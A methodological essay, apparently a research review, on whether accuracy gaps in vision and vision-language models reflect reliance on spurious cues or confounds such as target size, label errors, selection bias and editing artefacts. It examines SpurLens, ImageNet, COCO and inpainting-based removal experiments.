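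Size ranked first for cars and trucks. Controlling for it roughly halved the standard deviation of the scores across income groups, from 2.38 to 1.20 for cars and from 1.90 to 1.02 for trucks. Occlusion ranked first for pedestrians, but controlling for it reduced the standard deviation only from 4.80 to 4.45. Controlling for size instead of occlusion increased it to 5.89. Differences in size may have been masking part of the disparity between income groups, although some of the increase could be noise, since each comparison used fewer pedestrians.

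Size explained half of the disparity for two kinds of object and none of it for a third, so we can't assume, without checking, that it explains any given gap. Sudhakar and colleagues also point out that their method covers only labeled factors, considers them one at a time, and doesn't establish causation.

A similar check would be fairly easy for SpurLens. COCO and HardImageNet include outlines of the targets, which Hosseini and colleagues used to delete the targets in another experiment. The same outlines could be used to compare how large dogs with and without visible collars appear in the pictures. Blur and occlusion would take more work to measure.

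### Why a warning might not help

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by changing the question. They tested five alternatives on HardImageNet: taking a majority vote over three wordings, giving a general warning about misleading backgrounds, first asking for a description of the most prominent objects, warning about a list of possible cues, and warning about the single strongest cue. The table shows accuracy with and without the cue, and the gap between them.

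| Question | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 / 91.9 / 6.2 | 95.1 / 84.7 / 10.4 | 91.4 / 85.2 / 6.2 |
| Majority vote | 98.5 / 92.4 / 6.1 | 96.8 / 87.0 / 9.8 | 92.4 / 86.4 / 6.0 |
| General warning | 97.5 / 89.3 / 8.2 | 95.6 / 87.0 / 8.6 | 99.2 / 91.2 / 8.0 |
| Description first | 95.2 / 82.3 / 12.9 | 95.2 / 84.4 / 10.8 | 89.3 / 72.0 / 17.3 |
| List of cues | 96.5 / 85.9 / 10.6 | 73.3 / 63.2 / 10.1 | 94.8 / 81.2 / 13.6 |
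| Strongest cue | 97.0 / 88.9 / 8.1 | 95.2 / 85.6 / 9.6 | 89.6 / 82.7 / 6.9 |

None of the alternative prompts removed the gap, and several made it larger. The team concluded that the bias is a "fundamental issue" that better prompts can't fix. But we would expect the same result if the pictures without the cue were simply harder, because a warning about goggles doesn't make a distant dog sled easier to see. The experiment does count against superficial reliance that a model could drop when asked. But it can't distinguish deep reliance from small or blurry targets, because a warning would fail in both cases.

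Some of the prompts mainly changed how often the models answered "yes". The list of cues lowered Llama-3.2's accuracy by more than 20 points both with and without the cue, while its gap stayed at about 10 points. The general warning raised LLaVA's accuracy in both groups but also nearly doubled its hallucination rate on pictures with the cue, from 12.5% to 24.6%.

Asking for a description first roughly doubled Qwen2-VL's gap and nearly tripled LLaVA's, mostly by lowering accuracy on pictures without the cue. We would expect this if the targets in those pictures were small. A model that has to describe the most prominent objects will probably leave out a small one, and may then answer based on that description when asked whether the target is there. Nobody has tested this explanation.

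The team also looked for the bias in the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images for the language model. They averaged the representations of all the patches in each picture and trained simple classifiers to recognise the target from this average. The classifiers' gap averaged 8.2 points, which the team took as evidence that the image-processing part is itself biased. But a target that covers 5% of the patches contributes only 5% of the average, so the classifiers would miss small targets more often even if the background had no effect.

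Hallucinations are better evidence that the model relies on the cue, because the size of the target can't matter when there is no target. On COCO, Qwen2-VL wrongly reports a target in 13.5% of pictures with the cue and 1.8% of pictures without it, a difference of 11.7 points. Unlabelled targets and look-alikes could explain some of this, but the model probably does use the cue to some extent. If so, it presumably also uses the cue when a target is present but too small to see. If the model couldn't see 30% of the targets, and the cue raised the share of "yes" answers for them by the same 11.7 points, this would add about 3.5 points to the accuracy gap. The effect could be larger for barely visible targets, where a little extra evidence may change the answer.

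## Can labels and data collection produce the gap?

Each ImageNet photograph has only one official label. If a photograph of a whole car is labelled "car wheel", a classifier that answers "car" gets no credit, even though both are in the picture. Wang and colleagues found a gap of −54.2 points for car wheels, and the classifiers may have produced it by recognising the car and naming that instead. This is a simpler explanation than that seeing the car makes its wheels much harder to recognise.

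### Negative gaps

Wang and colleagues attribute their negative gaps to "spurious feature collision", in which a cue for one class, such as the body of a car, counts more towards another class. Collisions could be common, since 63.8% of the cues they had marked as spurious were essential to some other class.

They then compared their results with ReaL, an earlier correction of ImageNet's validation labels that can list several objects per photograph. By these labels, 14% of all validation photographs contain objects from more than one class. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, the share was 80% among the photographs with the strongest cues and 8% among those with the weakest. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class and they compared the top and bottom tenths, so these shares are about 20 out of 25 photographs and 2 out of 25.

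This difference is big enough to produce a huge negative gap without any recognition errors. Suppose a classifier recognises everything but has to give one answer, and when there are several objects, it names one other than the official label in a share w of cases. Then:

- accuracy with strong cues = 1 − 0.80w
- accuracy with weak cues = 1 − 0.08w
- gap = −0.72w

If the classifier picks the "wrong" object half the time, the gap is −36 points. If it does so three quarters of the time, the gap is −54 points, about the same as the gap for car wheels. The 80% and 8% figures are for five classes combined, so these gaps aren't estimates for car wheels alone.

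Wang and colleagues think the label problems probably result from collisions, but the two explanations differ on whether the classifier made a mistake. Flowers are a cue for the monarch butterfly and essential to the daisy. If the classifier answers "daisy" for a monarch on a thistle, it has made a mistake because of the flower, but the same answer is correct for a monarch on a daisy. Car wheels are like the daisy case, because a picture that shows a car's body contains a car.

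Across all classes with gaps below −20 points, ReaL lists more than one object in 42% of the photographs with strong cues. The other 58% have at most one listed object, so a wrong answer there could be a real error. But ReaL probably misses some objects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the whole validation set and found more than one class in 33.3% of photographs, compared with 14% in ReaL. Some of the difference comes from clothing and furnishings, such as T-shirts and window shades, which a classifier may be less likely to name.

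Single labels can also hide a classifier's reliance on a cue. If the cue raises accuracy by 15 points but competing objects in the same photographs lower it by 15, the measured gap is zero. If the photographs without the cue contain more competing objects, the gap will be positive even if the classifier ignores the cue.

The accuracy test in SpurLens avoids this problem because each question is about one target, so a model can answer "yes" for both the wheel and the car. The hallucination test on ImageNet still has the problem, because for each class Hosseini and colleagues treated 5,000 random photographs from outside the class as pictures without the target. One photograph officially labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard and a mobile phone. If the target were the keyboard, a correct "yes" would count as a hallucination. Such cases would be most common when the cue is present,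 since keyboards are usually near other computer equipment.

### Wrong labels

Some photographs don't contain the object in their label at all, so a model that correctly says "no" appears to have missed the target. Suppose this is true of a share e of the photographs in a group. The measured accuracy is then

measured PA = (1 − e) × PA + e × HR

where PA and HR are the model's true perception accuracy and hallucination rate. If the model ignores the cue, so that PA and HR are the same in both groups, the measured gap is

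gap = (e without the cue − e with the cue) × (PA − HR)

For example, suppose a model finds the target in 98% of images that contain it and hallucinates it in 2% of images that don't. If 15% of the labels are wrong without the cue and 5% are wrong with it, the gap is (0.15 − 0.05) × (98 − 2) = 9.6 points. This is larger than Qwen2-VL's average gap of 6.7 points on the 100 ImageNet classes.

ImageNet has enough wrong labels for this to matter. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of photographs contained nothing from any ImageNet class. In their team's earlier labels for 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), about 5% of photographs contained nothing from any ImageNet class. Estimates depend on the method, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024)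 mentions one audit that found an error rate of about 20%.

SpurLens needs far more photographs per class than the 50 in ImageNet's validation set, so it has to use the training set, which people have checked less thoroughly. *Flaws of ImageNet* describes an automatic check in which about 90% of training labels agreed with a model's predictions. The overall error rate matters less than how it differs between photographs with and without the cue, and these audits don't report that difference. Wrong labels could easily be more common in photographs without the cue. For instance, if someone mistakes a garden cart for a dog sled, the photograph probably has no snow in it.

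In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation pictures, with at least 11 people judging each object. Only 0.7% of the original labels named the wrong class. Because the bottom group in SpurLens is often a random sample, wrong class labels would typically contribute about one percentage point to a COCO gap, not 15.

Missing labels are much more common. The new annotations include 16,219 objects that the original ones left out, equal to 44.1% of the original total. The figure falls to 7.3% for objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and that at least 80% of the annotators put in the same class. Most of the missing objects are small, hidden or in crowds. In a separate check of 600 pictures, experts found that the original annotations left out 13.1% of the visible objects.

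Missing labels mainly affect the hallucination gap, which was 11.7 points for Qwen2-VL on COCO. They could explain the whole gap only if the share of pictures with an unlabelled target were at least 11.7 points higher when the cue is present. A difference that large is possible for some classes but seems too high for an average. Hosseini and colleagues also used Spurious ImageNet, a collection of pictures that contain a cue but not the target. Qwen2-VL reported the target in 9.5% of these, compared with 1.1% of random ImageNet photographs, so at least some of the hallucinations seem to be real.

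Hosseini and colleagues argue that an accuracy gap in CelebA isn't very meaningful, partly because the labels are noisy and hair colour is often ambiguous even to people. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to test whether hair-colour classifiers rely on gender. Qwen2-VL was right about 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but only 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. If more of the non-blond women than men have hair between blond and brown, this could explain the 6.9-point difference between them. But the same objection applies to COCO classes with unclear boundaries, where the team do interpret the gaps as reliance.

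Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) note in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that real groups may differ in label noise, so they also created artificial data in which the groups differed only in the label and the cue. Large models still got about 55% of cases wrong in the worst group, where the cue pointed to the wrong label. Reliance on the cue can therefore produce large gaps without any label noise, at least in models trained on data with a strong cue.

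### When annotators use the cue

COCO's only category for tables is "dining table". Annotators will easily recognise one with plates and chairs, but a bare table or a desk is harder to classify. If they leave it unlabelled, the accuracy test excludes it. If they label it a dining table because no other category fits, a model that predicts no dining table will be marked wrong, although many people would also say there isn't one.

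This could explain much of the gap for dining tables, which is 40.4 points for Qwen3.5 with a plate as the cue and 53.0 for GPT-4o-mini with a chair. Hosseini and colleagues excluded dining tables, keyboards and sports balls from the COCO hallucination test because these objects often appear without labels. They kept all three in the accuracy test, where the keyboard has one of the largest gaps. The missing labels suggest that annotators applied these categories inconsistently, though the existing labels may still be correct. Counting the desks among the 100 "dining tables" without chairs would help check this.

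Annotators can also use the cue to identify a target they can barely see. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object. In a photograph of a balloon, this included a distant minivan and its wheel, which people could recognise only from context after zooming in. The team then restricted the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing.

Under the first rule, nearly all the unrecognisable wheels in the collection would be attached to visible vehicles, because annotators wouldn't have labelled them otherwise. A model that ignored the vehicle would miss these wheels and have a negative gap. If it instead guessed from the vehicle, as the annotators did, it would get them right and its gap would be closer to zero. Relying on the vehicle would therefore raise the model's measured accuracy, and the reliance wouldn't show up as a large positive gap.

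Sometimes the surroundings are the best evidence for the label. Volkov and colleagues corrected one photograph's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An American desert in the background would also have been useful evidence for the sidewinder label.

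Annotators may also be swayed by suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues compared people who saw a proposed class for each object with people who saw no proposal. Those who saw one tended to confirm it, and the effect was clear for COCO's kitchen objects but weak or absent in a collection of driving scenes. A cue may influence annotators in a similar way. If a small round dish could be a cup or a bowl, they may call it a bowl because it has granola in it. In SpurLens, granola is the strongest cue for bowls for four of the five models, with gaps between 15.3 and 27.3 points.

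### Which pictures get in

Even with perfect labels, the choice of photographs can create a gap. Suppose there are 4,000 photographs of hydrants on streets and 200 of hydrants elsewhere, with the hydrant clear in half of each group. A model detects 98% of clear hydrants and 70% of unclear ones, and does not use the street as a cue. The table shows the results under three rules for including photographs.

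| Rule | Street: clear / unclear | Elsewhere: clear / unclear | Accuracy on streets | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,000 / 2,000 | 100 / 100 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0 |
| Keep 200 of each, choosing mostly clear street pictures | 180 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 95.2% | 84.0% | +11.2 |
| Overlook most unclear hydrants away from streets | 2,000 / 2,000 | 100 / 20 | 84.0% | 93.3% | −9.3 |

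Someone who wants equal numbers of both kinds might follow the second rule. Street pictures are plentiful, so they can pick clear ones, but they have to accept whatever they find elsewhere. The third rule might result from annotators looking for hydrants mainly on streets. This is *selection bias*, because clarity and the street are unrelated in the full set of photographs and the inclusion rule creates the connection.

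*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models fail on. Models can fail because a picture is difficult or because its label is wrong, so selecting failures also selects bad labels. About 32% of the pictures from ImageNet had no correct label. ReaL's annotators had rejected every proposed class for 39% of them, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Someone who searched a model's failures for targets without their usual cue would also collect many wrong labels, and the model would seem to need the cue.

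Selection can also link a label to many cues at once. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections that researchers use to test whether models treat men and women differently. They balanced the number of men and women, then trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. For colour, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels. For lighting, they did the same but kept only average colour and brightness values for each patch. For objects, they used a list of what a detector had found, and for the background, they blacked out the person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

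| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

The list of objects alone predicts gender in 71 to 81% of cases. If a model describes men and women differently in these collections, it may therefore be responding to the objects around them. But the categories aren't completely separate. The shrunken pictures still include the colour of people's clothes, and the blacked-out area shows the person's size and position. The audit also can't show whether these associations come from how people collected the pictures or from everyday life.

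### What relabelling can fix

Relabelling can fix the car wheel problem if the test accepts every object in the picture as a correct answer. It can also remove wrong labels and restore targets that annotators overlooked, as long as the pictures are still in the collection. Wang and colleagues suggest cropping some photographs to the labelled object instead. This makes the single label correct but also removes the cue, so a higher score on the crop wouldn't show whether the label or the cue had caused the error.

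Labels that depend on the cue are harder to fix, because new annotators who see the whole picture may also infer the target from the cue. They would have to judge the target with the cue hidden and be allowed to answer that they can't tell. Showing them model predictions could reintroduce the problem. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators boxes from OWLv2, the detector that SpurLens uses to find cues, and another model's top 20 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* acknowledges that such predictions may introduce bias, but says they also prevented many omissions.

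Relabelling cannot restore pictures that the collector left out, but weighting can sometimes compensate if the collector's rule is known. In the second row of the hydrant table, counting each unclear street picture nine times would restore the equal split and remove the gap, but the result would depend heavily on only 20 photographs. If the collector had kept no unclear street pictures, they would have none to weight and would need to collect some.

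New pictures help only if the collection method also changes. ImageNetV2, a newer test set, closely follows the original procedure, and Volkov and colleagues report that it has structural problems at a similar rate. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection without such associations, since nobody can label and balance every colour and background, and image generators have biases too. They recommend that researchers also edit the surroundings and report how much the bias score changes.

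## What do we learn by removing the cue from the same picture?

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained an image classifier on COCO and tested it on tennis rackets. It recognised 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without people. This 45.4-point gap comes from comparing different photographs, so confounders such as the size of the racket could explain some of it. When the team covered the people in pictures that contained both, leaving the rackets unchanged, the classifier's answer changed in 63% of those pictures.

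The second test is better evidence of reliance, because the racket has the same size, position and sharpness in both versions. But the edit can do more than remove the cue. Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes, which also added a new object to the pictures.

### Counting the answers that flip

Take n pictures that contain both the target and the cue. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the model says "yes" to picture i and 0 if it doesn't, and let Yᵢ′ be the same for the copy without the cue. The removal effect is the average difference:

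removal effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Yᵢ′)

Here is an invented example with 100 photographs of hydrants next to storm drains.

| | "Yes" without the drain | "No" without the drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the original | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| "No" to the original | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The model gives the same answer with and without the drain in 85 pictures, so these add nothing to the difference in accuracy. When the drain is removed, the model misses 12 hydrants it had recognized and recognizes 3 it had missed, so the effect is (12 − 3) / 100 = 9 points. If removing the drain made no difference on balance, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. The standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 for two separate groups of 100 photographs with the same accuracies.

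Plumb and colleagues count changes in either direction, so they would report 15% here, not 9. This lets them find cues that discourage an answer, such as a cat, which makes their classifier less likely to report a tie. But we can't calculate the exact removal effect for the rackets from such a count. If both of their figures apply to the same pictures, at most 13.4% of the answers could have changed from "no" to "yes", so the effect is between 36.2 and 63 points.

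The removal effect also divides the accuracy gap into two parts. If the model finds 79% of hydrants in other photographs that never had a drain, the gap is 92 − 79 = 13 points, and

accuracy gap = (92 − 83) + (83 − 79) = 9 + 4

The 9 points are the removal effect. The other 4 are the difference between two groups of pictures that both lack a drain, so either the photographs differ in some other way or the editing changed the result. For the rackets, this second part is between −17.6 and 9.2 points. If it is negative, rackets whose players have been removed are harder to recognise than rackets photographed alone. That is plausible, since a photograph of a racket without a player may be a close-up. In that case, the accuracy gap would understate the classifier's reliance on people. But errors caused by the grey boxes would also produce a negative number.

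### Covering the cue

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that covering part of a picture can be quite misleading, a problem they call *missingness bias*. As they blacked out more and more 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when they covered the squares that mattered least to the original prediction first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the picture, the predictions had little to do with the photograph.

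They also checked how this affects LIME, a popular tool that covers regions of a picture to find which ones a model uses. A good explanation should pick regions whose removal quickly changes the model's answer. For the ResNet-50, removing randomly chosen regions changed the answer about as quickly as removing the ones LIME chose. The researcher could therefore learn almost nothing from a changed answer about which region the model had used.

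Plumb and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, so missingness bias may account for part of their 63%, but probably not most of it. They tested about 2,700 pairs of COCO objects in the same way, and covering the second object changed the answer at least 40% of the time for only 29 pairs. If grey boxes alone changed answers that often, we would expect many more such pairs. However, tennis players can take up a lot of the picture, so covering them may change more answers than a typical box does. Some of the 29 pairs may also have reached 40% by chance, because a pair needed only 25 pictures to qualify, and with 25 pictures, ten changed answers are enough.

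Their list also suggests that how often two objects appear together is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses one to recognize the other. Removing sheep affected the classifier's answers about birds, although sheep were no more common in pictures with birds than in other pictures. The team also trained classifiers on 13 pairs of objects while controlling how often the two appeared together. For five of the pairs, the classifier did about as well on balanced data even when the objects almost always appeared together in training. SpurLens starts with GPT-4's list of things that commonly accompany the target, so it may include cues the model ignores and leave out some it uses.

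Retraining can reduce missingness bias. After Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares missing, black squares affected it much less. But a retrained model may not rely on the same cues as the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a linear correction to the model's output scores, which takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. The correction requires the raw scores, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

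### Filling the hole

The other option is inpainting, which fills the hole with something that looks like background. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, inpainted COCO photographs before either of the studies above. They made one copy of each photograph without the target and several that each kept the target but lacked one other object. A classifier that relies on the target should give its lowest score to the copy without it.

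In 34% of cases, at least one copy with the target scored lower than the copy without it. For the computer mouse, this happened more than 90% of the time, even though the classifier did well on ordinary test pictures, with an average precision of 0.88. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 after the team deleted the keyboard, but only 1.99 after they deleted the monitors and kept the keyboard.

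Both scores come from edited copies, so a general reaction to editing can't easily explain the result. But a picture counts towards the 34% if any one of its deletions causes a failure, so a single bad edit is enough, and pictures with many objects have more chances to fail. When Shetty and colleagues instead compared the copies' average score with the target, the figure fell to 24%.

According to *CrimEdit* (2025), basic inpainting models often put random unwanted objects in the hole. Newer ones learn from pairs of photographs with and without an object, and can also remove some of its visual effects, such as shadows. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses ObjectClear because it can edit beyond the object's outline to remove shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to exclude pictures with traces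 of the object, such as the red glow of a taillight after the car had been removed. Such traces would make the removal effect too small, because the model could still use them to detect that the cue had been there.

Large cues are also hard to remove. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because otherwise the inpainting model would have to invent most of the scene. In a second experiment, on street and indoor scenes, they didn't try to remove roads, sky or fields. A storm drain is easy to erase, but a road under a car has to be replaced with another surface. If someone replaces the road with grass, they measure the effect of that swap, which may be larger than the effect of having no road.

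Many of the SpurLens cues also touch their targets. A collar lies on the dog's fur, and a wrist rest sits against the keyboard. Editors often widen the area they erase to avoid leaving a rim of the cue. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a collection of scenes in which some objects are out of place, widens it by 20%. Around a collar, this would also erase a strip of the dog. Plumb and colleagues kept the target out of the erased area, but this may leave parts of the cue at the boundary. Even if the editor removes a tennis player cleanly, the racket hangs in mid-air, perhaps with finger-shaped gaps in its handle. A model may then miss the racket because it no longer looks much like one.

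*What Do They See?* (2026) uses a Gemini image tool to remove objects from road scenes one at a time. It argues that realistic inpainting lets us interpret a change in the output as a response to the missing object rather than to the editing. That seems too optimistic, since even a perfectly realistic edit can damage the target or add a new cue where the object was. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) more carefully acknowledges that an inpainting model fills the hole with what it predicts belongs there, and that the missing object may not be the only important difference. It therefore repeats the experiment with a very different inpainting model. The main result held, which is useful evidence because two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

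### Dropping image tokens

Vision transformers process a picture as a set of tokens, so a researcher can delete the tokens that cover an object and put nothing in their place. This doesn't work with an ordinary convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer usually kept its original answer even when large parts of the picture were missing. When its answer changed, the new one was still related to the picture.

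The researcher has to delete the cue's tokens before the transformer processes them, because its layers pass information between tokens. After a few layers, the tokens next to a storm drain may also contain information about the drain.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, deleted one token at a time from ImageNet pictures and measured how the model's output changed. They found that the training method greatly affected how much a model relied on a cue, even when the architecture was the same. Deleting single tokens probably understates reliance on large cues, because a street covers many tokens and the remaining ones still show a street.

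Hosseini and colleagues, the SpurLens team, also dropped tokens, but they dropped the target's and kept the cue's to measure how often models would still answer that the target was present. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for pictures with the cue, pictures without it and completely black pictures.

| Pictures | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardImageNet, with the cue | 50.2 | 31.5 | 45.7 |
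| HardImageNet, without the cue | 37.2 | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| HardImageNet, black | 6.6 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| COCO, with the cue | 35.3 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| COCO, without the cue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| COCO, black | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The team concluded from the higher rates in the first group that models "strongly rely on spurious correlations when the target object is absent". But the 50.2% and 37.2% rates come from different photographs, and nobody removed the cue from any of them, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure the effect of removing the cue. If the targets were larger and clearer in the pictures with the cue, they may have left larger, more recognisable holes and more visible shadows and reflections.

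More surprisingly, Qwen2-VL answers "yes" for 37.2% of the pictures that have neither the target nor much sign of the selected cue. It does so for only 6.6% of black pictures, so it isn't answering "yes" whenever a picture shows nothing. It may be using other cues, traces of the target, or the shape of the hole, or it may handle incomplete pictures badly. Hosseini and colleagues say the high rates probably arise because these pictures are unlike the models' training data.

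To test the cue, we would drop its tokens and keep the target's. This would be fairly easy for small cues, since the OWLv2 detector already draws a box around each one. It would need only one more pass through the 50 or 100 top-ranked photographs per class. It would work less well for snow around a dog sled, because a box around the snow would probably include the sled.

### Generating both scenes

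Researchers can also generate one set of pictures with the cue and another without it, instead of editing a photograph. Yang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* to check whether cues had caused GPT-4o's mistakes. Here the cue misleads the model instead of helping it find a target. For example, the model may answer that the weather is rainy when someone is holding an umbrella in sunshine.

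They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. The team kept the 124 correlations in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

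With ten pictures per group, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a model got half of the questions right and a feature had no effect, the feature would still pass about 13% of the time. With three chances, it would pass up to a third of the time. Of the 194 cases, 64% passed, so chance can't explain the whole collection, but some of the 124 correlations are probably due to chance.

The two sets also aren't copies of the same picture. Random differences between them would only add noise, as in any randomised experiment. But an image generator also learns from photographs, and may have learned the same associations as the model under test. Adding an umbrella to the description of a sunny street might also make the sky slightly greyer, which a reviewer might miss even if they would notice rain.

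Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the generated pictures with the misleading features. Accuracy ranged from 24.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 50.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, while random guessing would give 40.7%. The same models got 68 to 85% on 1,240 randomly chosen questions from the original benchmarks. The team attributed the difference to the features, but the benchmark questions were different and may have been easier. The generated pictures without the features are a better comparison because they use the same questions.

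Their experiment with warnings is more convincing. When they told models to look for spurious features and not to rely on them, GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, and Llama-3.2's rose from 29.8% to 52.5%. On the ordinary questions, both models' accuracy changed by no more than about two points. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the pictures were just hard to see. The warnings in SpurLens, by contrast, didn't remove the accuracy gap.

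Hirota and colleagues studied gender bias benchmarks. They avoided generators because they worried about adding new biases and changing several things at once. Instead, they used simple edits, such as blacking out 10, 20 or 30% of the objects, blurring the background, and shifting the hue or brightness. They measured how much each edit changed a bias score. The score is the difference between how often a model answers "yes" for men and for women when asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?"

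LLaVA-OneVision is a relative of the LLaVA model in SpurLens. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed its score by an average of 20.1%, and on COCO-gender even a weak blur changed it by 166%. Brightness changes usually moved the scores by less than 10%. The team concluded that current benchmarks measure reactions to objects and backgrounds rather than to gender.

The percentages are so large partly because the original scores are tiny. The 166% change, for example, is from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points. Some changes also don't grow with the strength of the edit. On COCO-gender, the score of another model, mPLUG-Owl3, changed by 29% with 10% of the objects blacked out but by only 7% with 30% blacked out, which looks more like noise than a steady effect of the objects. The brightness edits are also a weak control, because a slightly brighter photograph still looks like a photograph and one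 with black boxes doesn't. Blacking out areas of the same size that contained no objects would have been a better control.

### Separating the cue from the edit

For the hydrants, the equivalent control is to erase a piece of empty pavement as large as the drain and as close to the hydrant. If accuracy falls from 92% to 89% when the pavement goes and to 83% when the drain goes, then

adjusted effect = 89 − 83 = 6 points

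The other 3 points would have appeared whatever the editor had erased.

A second control is to edit the picture without removing the cue. The researcher erases the storm drain and has the inpainting model paint a new one in its place. If the model under test misses the hydrant as often with the repainted drain as with no drain, the editing is probably causing the misses. COOCo includes pictures in which a newly generated object of the same type replaces the original.

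People also need to confirm that the target is still recognisable after the edit. Hirota and colleagues showed people 200 strongly edited pictures and asked them the gender of the person in each one. The answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time for every type of edit and every benchmark. For hydrants, the reviewers should see only the edited copy, because someone who has seen the original knows where to look.

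Shetty and colleagues make a different argument against artefacts. In their second experiment, the model labelled every pixel of a scene. Removing an object usually had little effect on how the model labelled the others, and the large effects were limited to a few specific pairs of objects. They argue that if inpainting itself confused the model, every removal would disrupt the labelling. This is a good argument against general artefacts, but it doesn't rule out damage specific to a pair, such as a missing strip of fur under a dog's collar.

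They also trained the pixel-labelling model on edited pictures to make it less dependent on other objects. Before this training, removing a car noticeably changed the labelling of the road in 21% of pictures and of the sidewalk in 22%. Afterwards, the figures were at most 9% and 14%. They then tested both versions on natural photographs with and without cars. The table shows how well the predicted areas overlapped with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

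| | Road: with car / without / difference | Sidewalk: with car / without / difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.86 / 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Trained on edited pictures | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.19 |

Reducing the model's reliance on cars also reduced the gap between natural photographs with and without cars, which suggests that reliance had caused some of it. But most of the gap remained. For the road, the effect of removing a car fell by more than half, while the gap between photographs fell by less than a quarter. These measures aren't on the same scale, so we can't calculate how much of the gap came from reliance. Still, we would expect this result if the scenes without cars were also harder for other reasons.

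### What a clean removal effect leaves open

If removing the cue still has an effect under these controls, the model relies on the cue in those pictures, but it may not do so in others. For example, adding a storm drain to a picture of a hydrant in a warehouse might make no difference, and a drain that matters when the hydrant is small and blurry may not matter when it is large.

An effect of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the cue, either. If the kerb and the road are still there, they may provide the same evidence as the drain. A clear hydrant may also be enough for a "yes", even if the drain makes the model more confident. If the model's scores are available, comparing them, as Shetty and colleagues did, would reveal this change in confidence.

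A removal effect also doesn't show whether the model is wrong to use the cue. In the pixel-labelling experiment, removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of pictures, often because the model then labelled the pot as a trash can. Shetty and colleagues call this dependency "reasonable and harmless", since an empty pot does look more like a trash can. The removal effect was less than half as large for cars, which the model used to distinguish roads from sidewalks, but they call that dependency undesirable and potentially catastrophic for self-driving cars. Plumb and colleagues likewise leave the user to decide whether each pattern they find is spurious or valid.

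## What makes a cue spurious?

When air gets between a lung and the chest wall, the lung collapses, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model trained to find collapsed lungs can learn to look for the tube instead. Researchers call the tube a spurious cue, even though it is there because the lung collapsed.

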